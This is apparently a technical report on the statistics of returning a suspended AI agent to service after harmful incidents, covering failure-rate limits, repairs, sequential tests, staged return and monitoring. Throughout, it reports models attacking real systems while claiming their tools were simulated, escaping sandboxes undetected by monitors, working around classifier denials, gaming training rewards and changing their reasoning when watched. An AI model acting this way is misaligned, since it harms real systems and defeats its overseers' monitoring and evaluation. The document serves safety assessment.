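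GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs and called the results fake in 89%. If we leniently assume that every attack came from that 89%, it attacked in 36% of those runs and in none of the others. OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If GPT-6 Astra met similar tasks in service and believed they were simulated only that often, it would attack in about 1 run in 370, which is 27 times a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000. The 0.76% is also an average over all kinds of work, and the mistaken belief is probably more common in cybersecurity, where practice networks are normal.

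Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, as models wrongly did in the real incidents. The weakness of the models' arguments supports this. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer in the July incident was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated in 90% of its answers, though many human developers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. An agent whose errors all favour continuing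 will probably make some of them in service.

A model may be right that its tools are fake, which is a reason for caution in interpreting these runs. If its reasoning also gives good grounds for thinking so, the run shows what it does when nobody can be hurt, and a human security tester does the same on a practice network. Keeping the agent out of service because of such runs could mean withholding a safe one. It is also hard to tell what a model believed. In AISI's scenarios, the reasoning in a single run often described the services as real at one point and simulated at another, so sorting runs by whether the model held that belief simplifies what happened.

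The disagreement matters less if the operator can measure t, the share of service runs in which the agent takes real systems for fake ones. To measure it, the operator can continue real service runs from the logs, with simulated tools, and check how the agent's reasoning describes the systems it has been using. The runs should be long, because Mythos 5 recognised real outputs far better when shown them one at a time than it did during its incident. If the agent hardly ever makes the mistake, even in contexts like the incident, the operator has grounds to discount harm that occurred only when the agent correctly believed everything was fake. Without that evidence, it is safer to count the harm in full.

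### Narrowing the gap

The most realistic tests use real systems, but they can harm real people. Open internet access made AISI's July incident possible. It was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is. More realistic simulated tools and contexts taken from real logs are safer ways to make a test harder to recognise.

An outside reviewer may have no access to an operator's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts are still accurate enough for a rough check on a chatbot. The researchers have not shown that public data work for agents that use tools.

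An operator can also test for invariance directly by running the same contexts with cues that suggest a test and with cues that suggest real work. If the failure rates differ, basing the decision on the higher one is safer. Similar rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that recognises every version as a test will behave the same way in all of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

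A record from service needs no correction for test recognition as long as conditions stay the same, because the agent acts on its actual beliefs about its work. However, failures in service are hard to notice. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, according to 凤凰网, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. In 45% of the attempts it did carry out, it escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

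OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored. If this knowledge also changes an agent's actions, a clean record under close supervision will not predict how the agent behaves under looser supervision, and the operator has to restart the count of clean runs when supervision is relaxed.

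## Evidence after a repair

Changing the agent, like changing its supervision, may restart the count of clean runs. Suppose an agent made 100,000 checked runs with one failure, and the operator then repaired it. If the old runs no longer count, the operator needs another 29,956 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Counting all the old runs means assuming that the repair made nothing worse, and how reasonable that is depends mainly on what the operator changed.

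### Changing the surroundings or the model

The case for keeping the old record is strongest when the repair can only remove failures. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of adding an independent safety monitor to a self-driving car. The new version fails only in situations where the old version would also have failed, so the new failure rate cannot exceed the old one, whatever the old rate was. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete production databases works in much the same way.

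The argument assumes that the rest of the system behaves as before, but an agent may change its behavior in response to a barrier. Anthropic tested how the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which denies dangerous actions one at a time, would have handled Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. In a limited number of resamples, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried to get around the denial with similar actions, which the classifier also denied. A monitor that ends the run prevents such workarounds. The monitor Anthropic built for its test environments in August 2026 blocks the action, stops the task and alerts a person.

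New instructions also don't change the model's weights, but they enter the context of every run and can change the agent's behaviour in any of them. An instruction never to touch backups might prevent a deletion but also stop the agent from restoring data a customer needs. The old record is still relevant, but the subset argument no longer applies.

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can alter any of the model's behaviour. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to support a reliability claim for a new version of a machine-learning component with data from earlier versions, because nobody can explain the models well enough. If the operator instead restores an earlier version, that version's own record still applies in full. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its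 rewards, then resumed training from the earlier checkpoint with altered tasks, which again produced a new model.

Even when the subset argument applies, someone may have made a mistake in the design or the analysis. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues let φ stand for the assessor's confidence that the change is an improvement, however good or bad the old system was. With an unlimited clean record for the old system, the worst-case confidence that the new one meets a limit L after n clean runs of its own is

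φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Here ε is a stricter rate that the assessor already had some confidence in. When n is zero, the expression equals φ, so an assessor who is 95% sure of the repair can be only 95% sure that the repaired system meets the limit, however long the old record is. If L is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 clean runs after the repair raise that confidence to 98%.

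Suppose the assessor holds only the weaker belief that a separately built replacement is usually no worse than the old system. A very long clean record for the old system can then *lower* confidence in the new one, because the record is evidence that the old system was exceptionally good, and those may be the cases in which the replacement is worse. A retrained agent seems closer to a separately built replacement than to a system with an added monitor.

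### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules

A nuclear regulator faced a similar problem with the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Engineers had to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. That takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, the engineers would have to fix the fault. The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and repeating the test, which looks strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes.

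Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that the regulator's rule can be too lenient. Software that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each test, so even if every fix achieved nothing, it would have an even chance of passing within 69 attempts. The rule also ignores an early failure, which is evidence of poor quality.

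Their alternative counts every demand before and after the repair, as though the repair had changed nothing. They state the requirement in two ways. The first is 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The second is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They chose 46 so that both versions start with a test of 4,602 demands. After one failure, the first version requires 6,635 demands in total and the second requires 9,229.

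| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further clean demands for the limit on the rate | Further clean demands for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction, because a failure then always makes the next test longer than the original one. If a system has made n runs with r failures, the chance that the next m will be clean is approximately

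(n / (n + m))ʳ⁺¹

With no failures, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for the chance of surviving a further period. Each failure multiplies that chance by the same fraction again.

For the agent with one failure in 100,000 runs, both rules would require no further runs to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, because the old record already exceeds both totals. That is reasonable if the operator has only removed a permission, but if the operator has retrained the model, both rules would allow an untested model into service.

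The rules are cautious in giving the repair no credit, because some software faults can contribute several orders of magnitude more to the failure rate than others, and the engineers may have removed one that contributed very little. But the rules are incautious in ignoring the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault, which Littlewood and Wright acknowledge could make the system worse without limit. They thought a model of bad repairs would be worth having but hard to build.

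### Reasoning from the worst prior

Assessors using conservative Bayesian inference deal with such doubts by stating only beliefs they can defend. They then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and can say nothing about the other 10%. After n clean runs, the expected failure rate is at most

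[0.9y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ]

where y is 1 in 10,000 and z is whatever higher rate makes the result largest. Before any testing, z is 1, an agent that always fails, and the expected failure rate is about 10%. A single clean run rules that agent out. After 1,000 clean runs, the worst value of z is about 1 in 880, which is low enough for the agent to have had a fair chance of passing and high enough to matter. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 7,200.

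*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to an old system and a replacement that people believe to be better. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old. The worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11% before testing, 0.51% after 10 clean runs and 0.104% after 1,000. No number of clean runs brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs allow for both systems failing at exactly that rate. To support a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old system's failure rate may have been well below 0.1%.

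For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious level of confidence that the new version is no worse, since programmers succeed more often than they do damage. Using 50% in the same example only raises the expected rate after 1,000 clean runs from 0.104% to 0.129%. But the 50% is based on experience with people editing code, and retraining a model may go wrong more often.

They also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This shortcut looks safe but can understate the new system's failure rate. For an old system with an average rate of about 1 in 1,000, it gives an expected rate of 1 in 112,000 after 100,000 runs without a failure, while the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 1 in 38,000.

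Reusing the old estimate after a repair is too optimistic, even if the repair can only have improved the system, because it may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. Clean runs quickly rule out terrible systems, which leaves more of the probability on excellent ones, but they take much longer to rule out mediocre systems.

After a failure, the worst case can require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) recalculated the totals of Littlewood and Wright, who had treated every failure rate as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad kept only the prior probabilities that the rate lies below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, predicting 46 failure-free demands with 99% probability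 requires 46,861 test demands if none fails, instead of 4,602, and 52,320 if one fails, instead of 9,229.

With slightly vaguer beliefs, no clean record is long enough. If the middle band extends up to 1 in 4,000, the worst prior puts all of the lowest band's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and all of the middle band's probability on 1 in 4,000. The failure has already ruled out zero, so no rate below 1 in 4,000 remains possible, and clean runs cannot support one. An assessor of a suspended agent has this problem unless they can defend a belief specifically about the low rates.

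Littlewood and colleagues concede that such estimates can be too conservative to use directly. They recommend using them to check more favourable estimates. The assessor works out how much confidence in the repair a favourable estimate would require, then asks whether anyone can justify that confidence. This seems the best use for the conservative estimates here too, because an operator can usually get better evidence by testing the repair where the agent failed.

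### Testing the repair where the agent failed

Suppose an operator retrains Agent B, which fails 80% of the time in one rare context and never elsewhere. The operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the repair worked, in which case the agent now fails 1 time in 100,000, spread evenly over all contexts. If the repair did not work, the agent still fails as before, at an overall rate of 1 in 10,000.

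The operator first makes 3,000 ordinary runs, and all are clean. The chance of that is 97% if the repair worked and 74% if it did not, so the probability that the repair failed is now

0.2 × 0.74 / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.97) = 16%

Three thousand clean ordinary runs have lowered the probability that the fault remains only from 20% to 16%, because most of them never encountered the context that triggers it. If the operator instead replays that context 20 times and every replay is clean, the probability falls to about 3 in 10¹⁵. Two clean replays would lower it to 1%, which would otherwise take about 36,000 clean ordinary runs.

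The calculation leaves out repairs that work only for the exact situation replayed. Training on the incident's transcript might teach the agent to refuse only that command on that system, and a new instruction might name only the database that the agent deleted. Such a patch would pass 20,000 identical replays as easily as 20. If the operator's 80% consists of 60% for a general repair and 20% for a narrow patch, the probability of a narrow patch after the clean replays is 25%, and more of the same replays will not change it.

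Testing the agent in different versions of the context can reveal a patch that covers only some of them. The table is based on the assumption that the agent still fails 80% of the time in any version that the patch does not cover.

| Share of versions the patch covers | Chance of passing 20 identical replays | Chance of passing 20 different versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 1 in 110 billion |
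| 50% | almost 100% | 0.004% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 19% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 44% |

Testing 20 versions easily exposes a very narrow patch, but it doesn't easily expose a patch with only a few gaps. To set a 1% limit on the average failure rate across versions, the test needs 299 clean runs, each in a different version.

The versions should be held out, meaning that nobody making the repair has seen them. The operator can write them before the repair, check that the unrepaired agent fails in them, and set them aside. They also lose their value if the operator uses them to choose between repairs. If ten separate patches each cover 90% of versions, there is about a 73% chance that at least one will pass the 20-version test, although each leaves 10% of versions uncovered.

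Replaying only one incident can be misleading, as Anthropic's replays with newer models show. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every resample from the step where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, so an operator who replayed only that incident would have seen no failures. But Opus 5 almost always proceeded when it started from the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours. Opus 5 is a separate model, not a patched Mythos 5, and it was continuing another model's actions for a single turn, so these results do not estimate its failure rate in service.

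After retraining, the operator also has to test whether the agent has become worse elsewhere, using new runs drawn from the service profile. The operator should record the type of each failure in those runs. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that count failures without their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their example is a vehicle monitor that can brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger. Similarly, a repaired agent might delete less data but leave more customers without a backup, a change that would not be visible in the total number of failures.

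### The successors to Mythos 5

The table compares eight of Anthropic's models on the rebuilt capture-the-flag exercise (first column) and the sandbox tasks (second column).

| Model | Severely harmful action | Sandbox-escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
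| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, look much safer than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but they improve on the older models only in the second. In the first, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 already had lower rates than either new model, so most of the apparent progress comes from how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. Anthropic is wary of ranking the models precisely, and part of the drop may come from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

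A large relative improvement is also not enough for a return to service. Opus 5's 31% is less than two fifths of Mythos 5's rate, but it is 31 times a tolerable context failure rate of 1%. The 0% for Mythos 5.1 in the sandbox scenario is more promising. If that test had 150 runs, as the capture-the-flag test did, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 2%.

Successive models differ in too many ways to show which change in training helped. Anthropic came closer to a controlled test by training another version of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint halfway through its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. This version was trained with more "alignment environments". In one kind, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only by accepting this instead of trying to get around the obstacle.

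Anthropic then scored biased reasoning, such as explaining away a clear prohibition, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. The median was 6 at the halfway checkpoint, 4 for the final Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with more alignment environments. Since the original training also lowered the score, the fair comparison for the added environments is between 4 and 2. This is good evidence that they reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence about harmful actions, which the score does not measure.

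Anthropic had earlier versions of a few of these environments when it first trained Mythos 5. It trained one version with them and one without, and the second was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now regards removing the environments as a mistake. A repair can go wrong in the same way if a change made for convenience does harm that the tests are too imprecise to distinguish from noise.

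### Whether the cause must be known

The nuclear regulator would not license software with a known fault, even if the statistics showed that it met the target. Engineers therefore had to find the cause of every failure and remove it. In conventional software, the cause is usually a piece of code that an engineer can identify and correct. Engineers can seldom trace a trained model's failure to such a specific cause.

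Anthropic knows that the open internet connection was the immediate cause of its incidents. It also knows a good deal about the contexts that trigger the behaviour, such as an impossible task with no way to end it. It found no single root cause and does not know why training gave Mythos 5 such a strong disposition. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated.

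Flawed training tasks are one possible cause. During a freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The Opus 4.8 variant that attacked the simulated Hugging Face had trained on 80 environments with this weakness, and it had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. The experiment shows that such tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause.

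Knowing why an agent failed is most valuable for judging a repair in contexts the tests don't cover. Replays can show that the repair works in the contexts someone thought to build. If the operator also knows the cause of the failure and has removed that cause, there are grounds to expect improvement in other contexts too. Without that knowledge, a narrow patch and a general repair can look the same until the agent meets a variation of the problem that wasn't tested.

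Strictly requiring a known cause before returning an agent to service would still be a mistake. Current methods may not be able to find the cause, so the requirement could keep a well-tested agent out of service indefinitely. It would also reward operators for settling on an explanation too early. Anthropic's first account, that its models had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones, lasted less than six weeks.

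A better condition is that the operator can identify the trigger, meaning the features of the context that make the harm likely. The operator should show their effect by adding and removing them in replays. Knowing the trigger is enough to write held-out versions of the context for testing and to block the context if necessary. If the operator also knows what in training caused the harm, the test can be smaller. If not, the retrained agent should have to pass in a wider range of contexts and work behind a barrier that does not depend on the model. If a repair makes the harmful action impossible, the operator does not need to know the cause in training and only has to check that the agent has no other way to do the same harm.

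## Staged return and sequential testing

An agent that has passed every test may still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. An operator can limit the damage by returning the agent to service in stages. At first the agent makes few runs, with few permissions, on work where mistakes do little harm. The operator relaxes these limits as the agent completes more runs without failure.

### Limiting exposure

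A cap on exposure limits the harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose an agent that issued improper refunds returns for 200 runs, with at most one refund per run, and the payment system blocks any refund above $50. Even if every refund is wrong, the loss is at most $10,000, and this limit does not depend on earlier tests. If those tests support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and conditions in service match those in the tests, the expected loss is at most 200 × 0.01 × $50, or $100.

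If the operator also halts the agent at its first failure, the expected number of failures in the stage is at most one, whatever the failure rate. This limit holds only if someone notices the failure immediately. If 1,000 copies make ten runs a day each and failures take three days to detect, the agent makes another 30,000 runs before the operator can react. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 30 of those runs fail. An early stage should therefore use few copies as well as few runs.

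The number of clean runs so far can set the size of the next stage. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, and an agent failing at that rate would fail once on average in the next n/3 runs. An operator who accepts that risk can increase the total number of runs by a third at each stage, so going from 3,000 clean runs to a million takes 21 stages. If the operator accepts three expected failures per stage at that rate, the total can double each time and only nine stages are needed.

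Operators can restore permissions in stages too. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what its design enables it to do (its affordances). Operators could use the same factors to decide which permissions to restore first. An agent could begin with scheduling and summaries, using a fixed set of tools. Payments, deletions and outgoing messages would come last because the framework classes them as irreversible.

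Clean runs from an early stage are evidence only about harms that were possible in that stage. A thousand clean runs without permission to delete files provide no evidence of how often the agent would delete the wrong one, so each new permission needs its own count of runs. The operator can start that count safely by letting the agent request deletions that a person approves or refuses, so that a bad request counts as a failure but does no damage.

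Staging is better at limiting the harm from a rare bad context than at finding it, because a short stage will probably not include that context. Replaying the incident is still necessary before the first stage.

### Wald's sequential test

In a fixed-size test, the operator chooses the number of runs in advance. In a sequential test, the operator reviews the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough to decide either way. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test.

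Suppose a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and a rate of 1 in 1,000 is not. After k failures in n runs, the record is more probable at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one by a factor of

ratio = (0.001/0.0001)ᵏ × (0.999/0.9999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean run lowers it slightly. In natural logarithms, a failure adds 2.303 and a clean run subtracts 0.0009005.

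For error rates of 5%, the operator rejects the agent when its record is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one, and accepts it when this ratio falls to 1/19 or less. At the unacceptable rate, the probabilities of all records that end in rejection add up to at most 1, so at the acceptable rate they add up to at most 1/19. An acceptable agent therefore has at most a 1/19 chance of rejection, or about 5%. By the same reasoning, an unacceptable agent has at most a 1/19 chance of acceptance.

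The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, so an agent with no failures is accepted after 2.944/0.0009005 = 3,270 runs. Each failure adds 2.303/0.0009005, or about 2,560, clean runs to that requirement.

| Failures so far | Accept at about run | Reject if the latest failure came by about run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 | – |
| 1 | 5,830 | one failure is never enough |
| 2 | 8,390 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 10,940 | 4,400 |

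An agent at the acceptable rate finishes this test in about 4,200 runs on average, and one at the unacceptable rate in about 2,500. A fixed-size test that keeps both errors within 5% takes about 6,300 runs and allows two failures. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average at either the acceptable or the unacceptable rate. The guarantee assumes independent runs, as does the fixed-size test, so both fail when testers repeat a few scenarios.

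The word "accept" can mislead, because 3,270 clean runs leave a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,090, not the acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs, five times the acceptable rate, still passes about 38% of the time. An operator whose tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 should therefore use it as the test's *unacceptable* rate and set a lower acceptable rate, such as 1 in 100,000. Passing then takes about 32,700 clean runs.

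### Repeated looks and retries

Wald's thresholds allow a decision after every run, but an ordinary confidence limit is valid only for a single planned look. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 0.1%, and the operator will return the agent to service as soon as the ordinary 95% upper limit falls below that rate. The limit does so at 2,995 runs with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first look but an 11% chance of passing at one of the four, and it will eventually pass if the looks continue indefinitely.

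The extra risk comes from giving the agent another chance after a failure. An operator who ends the test at the first failure can check the results after every run without raising the error rate, because the agent still has to complete all 2,995 runs without a failure.

Trying several versions of an agent has a similar effect. If ten candidates each fail at exactly the tolerable rate and each takes a test with a 5% false-pass rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The operator may then return that candidate to service with a test report that looks as good as any other. Retries mainly let through agents near the limit. A candidate that fails at twice the tolerable rate passes a zero-failure test 0.25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten such candidates passes is about 2.5%. But if the test omits the incident's context, every narrow patch may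 pass at the first attempt, and correcting for retries will not help.

### Budgets for error

The simplest remedy is to set a total error budget and divide it among the candidates. With ten candidates and a 5% budget, each takes a test with a 0.5% false-pass rate. If the tolerable failure rate is 0.1%, each candidate then needs 5,296 clean runs instead of 2,995.

An operator who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can spend half of the budget on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on. The first attempt requires 3,688 clean runs, and each later one requires about 693 more than the one before. The extra runs seem a reasonable burden for a retry, and a much smaller one than finding out in service that an unsafe candidate passed by luck.

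An e-value is a more flexible measure of evidence. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. To test the hypothesis that an agent's failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000 runs, the operator can start at 1, multiply by 0.9999/0.999 after each clean run, and divide by 10 after each failure. The resulting number is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. If there are no failures, the number reaches 20 after about 3,330 runs.

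Unlike the two-sided test, this test can continue for as long as the operator likes, so the operator can carry the e-value from one stage over to the next. This is valid only if the agent is unchanged and the evidence concerns the same harm in the same service profile.

The operator can also calculate an e-value for every possible failure rate and keep only the rates whose e-values have stayed below 20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The table compares ordinary upper limits with those from a confidence sequence that tests each rate against a rate one-tenth as high.

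| Failures in n runs | 95% upper limit, one planned look | 95% upper limit, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.3/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.9/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.4/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 16.1/n |

A confidence sequence lets an operator check the results any number of times, and it requires only about a tenth more runs as long as no failures have occurred. The number of extra runs rises with the number of failures, partly because this sequence suits very low failure rates. The confidence sequence is usually the better choice for a staged return, because the operator will want to check the results every day and cannot say in advance when the decision will come.

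These corrections work only if the number of attempts is known, so an operator should register each attempt before it starts and publish the total, including tests abandoned after an early failure. Otherwise, a regulator or customer who sees one passing report cannot tell whether it came from the first attempt or the tenth.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A one-year pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 has stages of this kind. In it, Nolla Health's AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The system is entering service for the first time, so there is no earlier incident to explain, but the stages show how much evidence such counts can supply.

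The table is based on the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column shows what an error-free record would establish if each patient counts as one case.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | 95% upper limit on the error rate after zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 100 | two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | about 3% |
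| 2 | up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | about 0.6% |
| 3 | later patients | a 10% monthly sample, plus every escalation or side effect | depends on the number sampled |

Published descriptions of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports weekly reviews and monthly samples of at least 10%, which matches the company's description. If the second stage's 500 patients do not include the first 100, the upper limit after both stages falls to 0.5%.

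Zero errors is also stricter than the pilot requires. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If agreement is measured over 100 cases, the system can disagree with physicians on five, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. The company says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would meet the agreement requirement about 79% of the time.

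Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events is only weak evidence about a rare harm. Seeing none in 500 patients is still consistent with a rate of 1 in 170. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before it hurts anyone, so their disagreements with the system measure its safety better than patient outcomes do.

Safety depends more on tight limits on how much harm an error can cause. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it must block or escalate cases involving minors, pregnancy or severe acne. With these restrictions, an error rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for mild acne. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a system that prescribed drugs with dangerous side effects.

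In the third stage, a physician has to review 500 randomly sampled prescriptions to support the same 0.6% limit. At a 10% sampling rate, that takes 5,000 prescriptions, and any one error that causes no complaint or visible side effect has a 90% chance of escaping review.

An earlier Utah pilot uses Doctronic's AI system to renew existing prescriptions. The original agreement allowed the system to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 within each group of medications. If there were ten equally common groups, 250 error-free prescriptions in total would leave an upper limit of 1.2% on the overall error rate but 11% on the rate in each group. With 250 error-free prescriptions in every group, the limit for each would be 1.2%, so the new rule addresses the context failure rate as well as the overall one.

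Doctronic's results also suggest that a perfect record is unlikely. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with the AI in most cases over the first five months, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and the data came from the company's own physicians. The state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the disagreements carried at most minor-to-moderate risk about three months in. An operator can use such a severity scale to count harmless differences of opinion less than dangerous errors.

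### Monitoring after return

Once an agent works without prior approval, the operator sees only the failures that a monitor, a reviewer or a customer detects. If the detection rate is d, then n runs with no detected failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(nd), not 3/n.

The monitor's detection rate is uncertain. If the operator plants 50 known failures among the runs and the monitor catches 45, the detection rate is at least 80% at 95% confidence. After 10,000 runs with no real failure detected, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 3/(10,000 × 0.8), or about 1 in 2,670. Because either estimate could be wrong, the combined confidence is about 90%. The calculation also assumes that the planted failures resemble real ones. An agent's misleading reasoning can lower a monitor's detection rate, as Mythos 5's did in Anthropic's tests.

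Wald's test is unsuitable for watching an agent over months, because a long good record can hide a recent change. After 100,000 clean runs, the logarithm of the ratio is about −90, and 39 failures in quick succession would only bring it back to zero. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + 2.303 for a failure, or − 0.0009005 for a clean run)

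An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, and the operator then investigates or suspends the agent. With a threshold of 2.944, two failures within about 1,850 runs set off the alarm, however good the earlier record was. The table shows the average number of runs before an alarm for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Agent failing 1 time in 10,000 (false alarm) | Agent failing 1 time in 1,000 (correct alarm) |
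|---|---|---|
| 2.944 | 69,000 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 490,000 | 3,500 |

At 10,000 runs a day, the lower threshold would produce a false alarm about once a week. The higher one would produce one about every seven weeks and take only three more hours to detect the tenfold increase. That delay allows 1.3 extra failures on average, so the higher threshold is better unless each failure is very harmful. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, the operator should set the scores and thresholds using detected rates of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, and expect the alarm to take twice as long.

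A chart of all failures can miss a persistent disposition to fail in a rare context, so the operator should compare the contexts of any two failures. Suppose Agent A and Agent B have each failed once in a context that makes up one in 8,000 runs. Agent B's next failure is certain to be in that context, while Agent A's has a 1 in 8,000 chance. A second failure in the same context therefore favours B by 8,000 to 1. It justifies suspending the agent, or at least blocking that context, long before the overall failure rate looks unusual.

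A single event can justify suspension if the harm is serious enough. In Utah's pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says such an event also pauses autonomous prescribing and restores physicians' review of every case. Returning to this earlier stage keeps the service running while investigators look for the cause.

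A single-event rule suits only harms that the operator expects almost never to happen. An agent that fails at an acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 runs and makes 10,000 runs a day has a 63% chance of failing at least once on its first day. An operator who would suspend it for one failure in practice tolerates only a much lower rate, and should have tested for that rate before returning the agent to service.

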